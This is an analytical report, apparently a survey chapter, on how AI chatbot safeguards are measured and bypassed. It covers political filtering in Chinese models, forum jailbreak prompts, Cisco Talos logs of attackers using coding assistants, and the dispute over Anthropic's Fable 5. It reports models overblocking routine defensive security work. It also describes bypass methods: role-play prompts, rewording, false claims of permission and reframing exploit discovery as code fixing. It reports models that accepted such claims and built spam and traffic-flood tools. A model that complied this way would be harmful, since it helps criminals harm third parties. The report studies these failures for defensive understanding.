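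Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, and Doubao blocked only 14. These figures do not show how often the services block ordinary political questions, because the team chose questions likely to trigger a block. They also do not show that Doubao is more open, because the study counted only blocks by external filters, and a model can also learn to avoid a subject without one. Ablove and colleagues found similar input blocking when they tested from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but they report no tests from mainland China, and all five services have changed since.

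### How firmly a model withholds an answer

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, studied political refusals by giving ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community requests that differed in one feature at a time. One experiment set the same activity in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. They also refused more often when a request would help people organise, even if the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media had similarly found that censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring people together.

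This method can reveal the rule a system follows, but not which part of the system enforces it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a provider's filters from restrictions learned in training. The difference between China and other settings also appeared in open-weight models, which suggests that training accounts for at least part of it.

The lower refusal rate for fictional places may not be a failure of the safeguard. A real government has less reason to care about a plan for a rally in an invented country, so *h* may have fallen along with *s*.

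Liu and colleagues also found that the models that refuse most often are not the hardest to get around by rewording. A model's initial refusal rate can therefore be a misleading measure of how much it withholds. In a hypothetical example, two models each receive 100 political requests, and a tester rewords each refused request up to five times. Model A refuses 90 at first but answers 70 of those after rewording, so it withholds 20 answers. Model B refuses 50 at first and answers 10 of those after rewording, so it withholds 40.

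A test with a fixed number of attempts gives a lower bound on how many refused answers rewording can obtain. Rewording can obtain at least 70 of the answers model A refused to give. The model firmly withholds at most 20, since a sixth attempt or a more skilled tester might have obtained some of those. These bounds hold only if the judge assessed the answers correctly and each reworded request still asked for the same thing.

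How hard a filter needs to be to evade depends on its purpose. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that censorship can work through friction, because a little extra effort deters many users even if determined ones get through. That may satisfy a government that wants to keep most people from reading about a protest, but it cannot satisfy a company that wants to keep weapon instructions from everyone, since one persistent user is enough to cause harm.

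### Prompts from public forums

People shared early jailbreak prompts publicly, so researchers could collect them. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, dating from December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels users had given them. The study takes its name from a popular prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character without rules. Most of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once, but the users of 28 accounts kept improving theirs for more than 100 days.

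The five most effective jailbreak prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. Three external filters lowered the success rate of jailbreak prompts only slightly, OpenAI's moderation service by about 9 percentage points and the other two by 3 and 2.

After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on November 6, 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts tested by Shen and colleagues now succeeded less than a tenth of the time. They inferred from this drop that OpenAI had added a safeguard without disclosing it. When they changed a tenth of the words in the most effective of the remaining prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. A safeguard that recognises the wording of known prompts would fail in this way, but the test does not show whether OpenAI had added a separate filter or trained the model further.

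In the tests by Chang and colleagues, by contrast, rewording weakened the jailbreak prompts themselves. The ChatGPT prompts were long, averaging 555 tokens, and a character without rules is still recognisable after a few changes of wording. Rewording evidently reduced the safeguard's ability to recognise these prompts more than it reduced their effect on the model.

Prompts posted on forums have the same weakness as published benchmarks, because developers can train on them. People who want a disguised prompt to keep working also have a good reason not to post it.

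Old prompts copied from forums now work much less well, judging by the results of Pratap and colleagues and of Niloy and Rahaman. Longer conversations are still a weakness. CSO Online's *AI models more vulnerable than claimed when faced with iterative attacks* (2026) describes a Cisco study in which leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Amazon did significantly worse against attacks spread over several turns than against single prompts.

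### Prompts left on attackers' machines

Forum prompts show what people are willing to share, which may differ from what criminals use. Better evidence on criminals comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco. AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log prompts on the user's machine. The hackers in the study had accidentally exposed their logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

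Talos found that users in the logs usually claimed to have permission, for example by saying they owned the equipment, and the model complied. Others said they were taking part in a hacking contest or a bug bounty. Some divided the work into parts or described it in neutral terms. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Austin Larsen of Google's Threat Intelligence Group reports in *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* that attackers have posed as students in a hacking competition.

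One user in the Talos logs was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model first objected that the recipients had never signed up to the service named in the messages. When the user replied that they were former members, the model accepted this without evidence and supplied its own explanation for why the files had the names of other companies. In another case, a user said he was testing his home network's defences against floods of traffic. The model began to resist when it became clear that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but it had already built the basic tool.

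A false claim of permission differs from paraphrase and encoding because the harm depends on a fact outside the text. An honest engineer and a criminal can send the same message, which would get the same score *s(x)* from either of them. Normalisation does not help, and a more capable filter helps only if later messages contradict the claim. The provider has to either check who the user is or block honest professionals too. Anthropic does the latter with Fable 5. Until the company has better ways to limit access to people it can trust, Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing and the development of exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), although security professionals do both every day.

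Laboratory studies have focused much more on encodings, which got past many guard models in benchmark tests. That focus may still be justified despite the evidence from the logs. An attacker has no reason to use a cipher while a plain lie works, but might try one if providers began to check claims of permission. The companies behind these coding tools may also filter requests about biological weapons differently from requests about hacking, and an unsupported claim of permission might not get a biological weapons request past the filter.

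Selection may also explain some of the difference. Attackers who leave their logs exposed are careless, and careless people may be less likely to use elaborate methods. Suppose 20% of attackers use encodings, and 1% of those attackers expose their logs, compared with 10% of the rest. Only about 2% of exposed logs would then come from attackers who use encodings.

Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection, but its main findings include no success rate to compare with a benchmark. The cases also vary in strength as evidence. For one French-speaking operator who stole passwords and access keys, Talos recovered instruction files and tools but no conversation, so the model's refusals, if any, are unknown. Another attacker abandoned a model that refused and completed the task with an uncensored one, so even a perfect filter would have had a limited effect.

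### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to selected partners because it is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers that pass blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the restriction on cyberattacks as having been broken almost immediately. The first public claim came from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the hacker had only coaxed the model past its own refusals, which does not disable the separate classifiers. It also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained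 only public information. Readers cannot easily check from a screenshot which model wrote an answer, and Anthropic, which can, has an interest in the outcome. Such claims are also weak evidence of how often attempts succeed, since hackers who fail have much less reason to post their results.

The second claim had larger consequences. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told government officials on June 11 that its researchers had jailbroken the model. The next day the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

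Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review the research, gives the fullest outside account of Amazon's findings in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned the output into scripts that tested the fixes, which took several manual steps. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model had to find the flaws to fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

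Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may be one of the test scripts, because testing a security fix often requires trying the attack it should stop.

Everyone agrees that the filter blocked one request and allowed another that led to much the same information. They disagree about the harm, *h*, which each side measured differently.

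The government focused on what the safeguards were blocking. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it was hard to deny that a way past the barrier between Fable and Mythos was serious. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that officials had given Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat.

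Anthropic reviewed what had come through and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the first request was close to harmless, and the classifier had blocked it only because of the wide safety margin. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* distinguishes this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which no tester had found. Anthropic argues that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

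Moussouris denied that this was a bypass. Defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, so she considered the first refusal the mistake, not the later answer. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their argument that other models can do the same work and that Fable 5 was already notorious for blocking basic defensive tasks. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the research when they signed. Their letter is good evidence of what security work needs and what other models can do, but not of what Amazon found.

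The published evidence supports Anthropic's account of how harmful these particular outputs were. It does not show whether the same rewording would also have unlocked abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Finding known flaws is a poor test of that, because weaker models can find many of them too. The one exploit demonstration is also harder to dismiss as routine defensive work, because Anthropic's list from July includes exploit development among the uses that the classifiers should block.

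Anthropic's draft severity scale would rate a jailbreak by what it adds to the tools available at the time. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak counts as serious if no other tool could have found the flaw yet, but scores 0 today because every scanner detects it. The filter fails in the same way in both cases, so the score doesn't measure how well the filter works.

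The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The block rate is evidence against her first prediction, at least for the technique as Amazon reported it. Anthropic has not said how well the classifier works when someone rewords the request again, which was the weakness of the ChatGPT safeguard in 2023. Her second prediction has more support, because Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.
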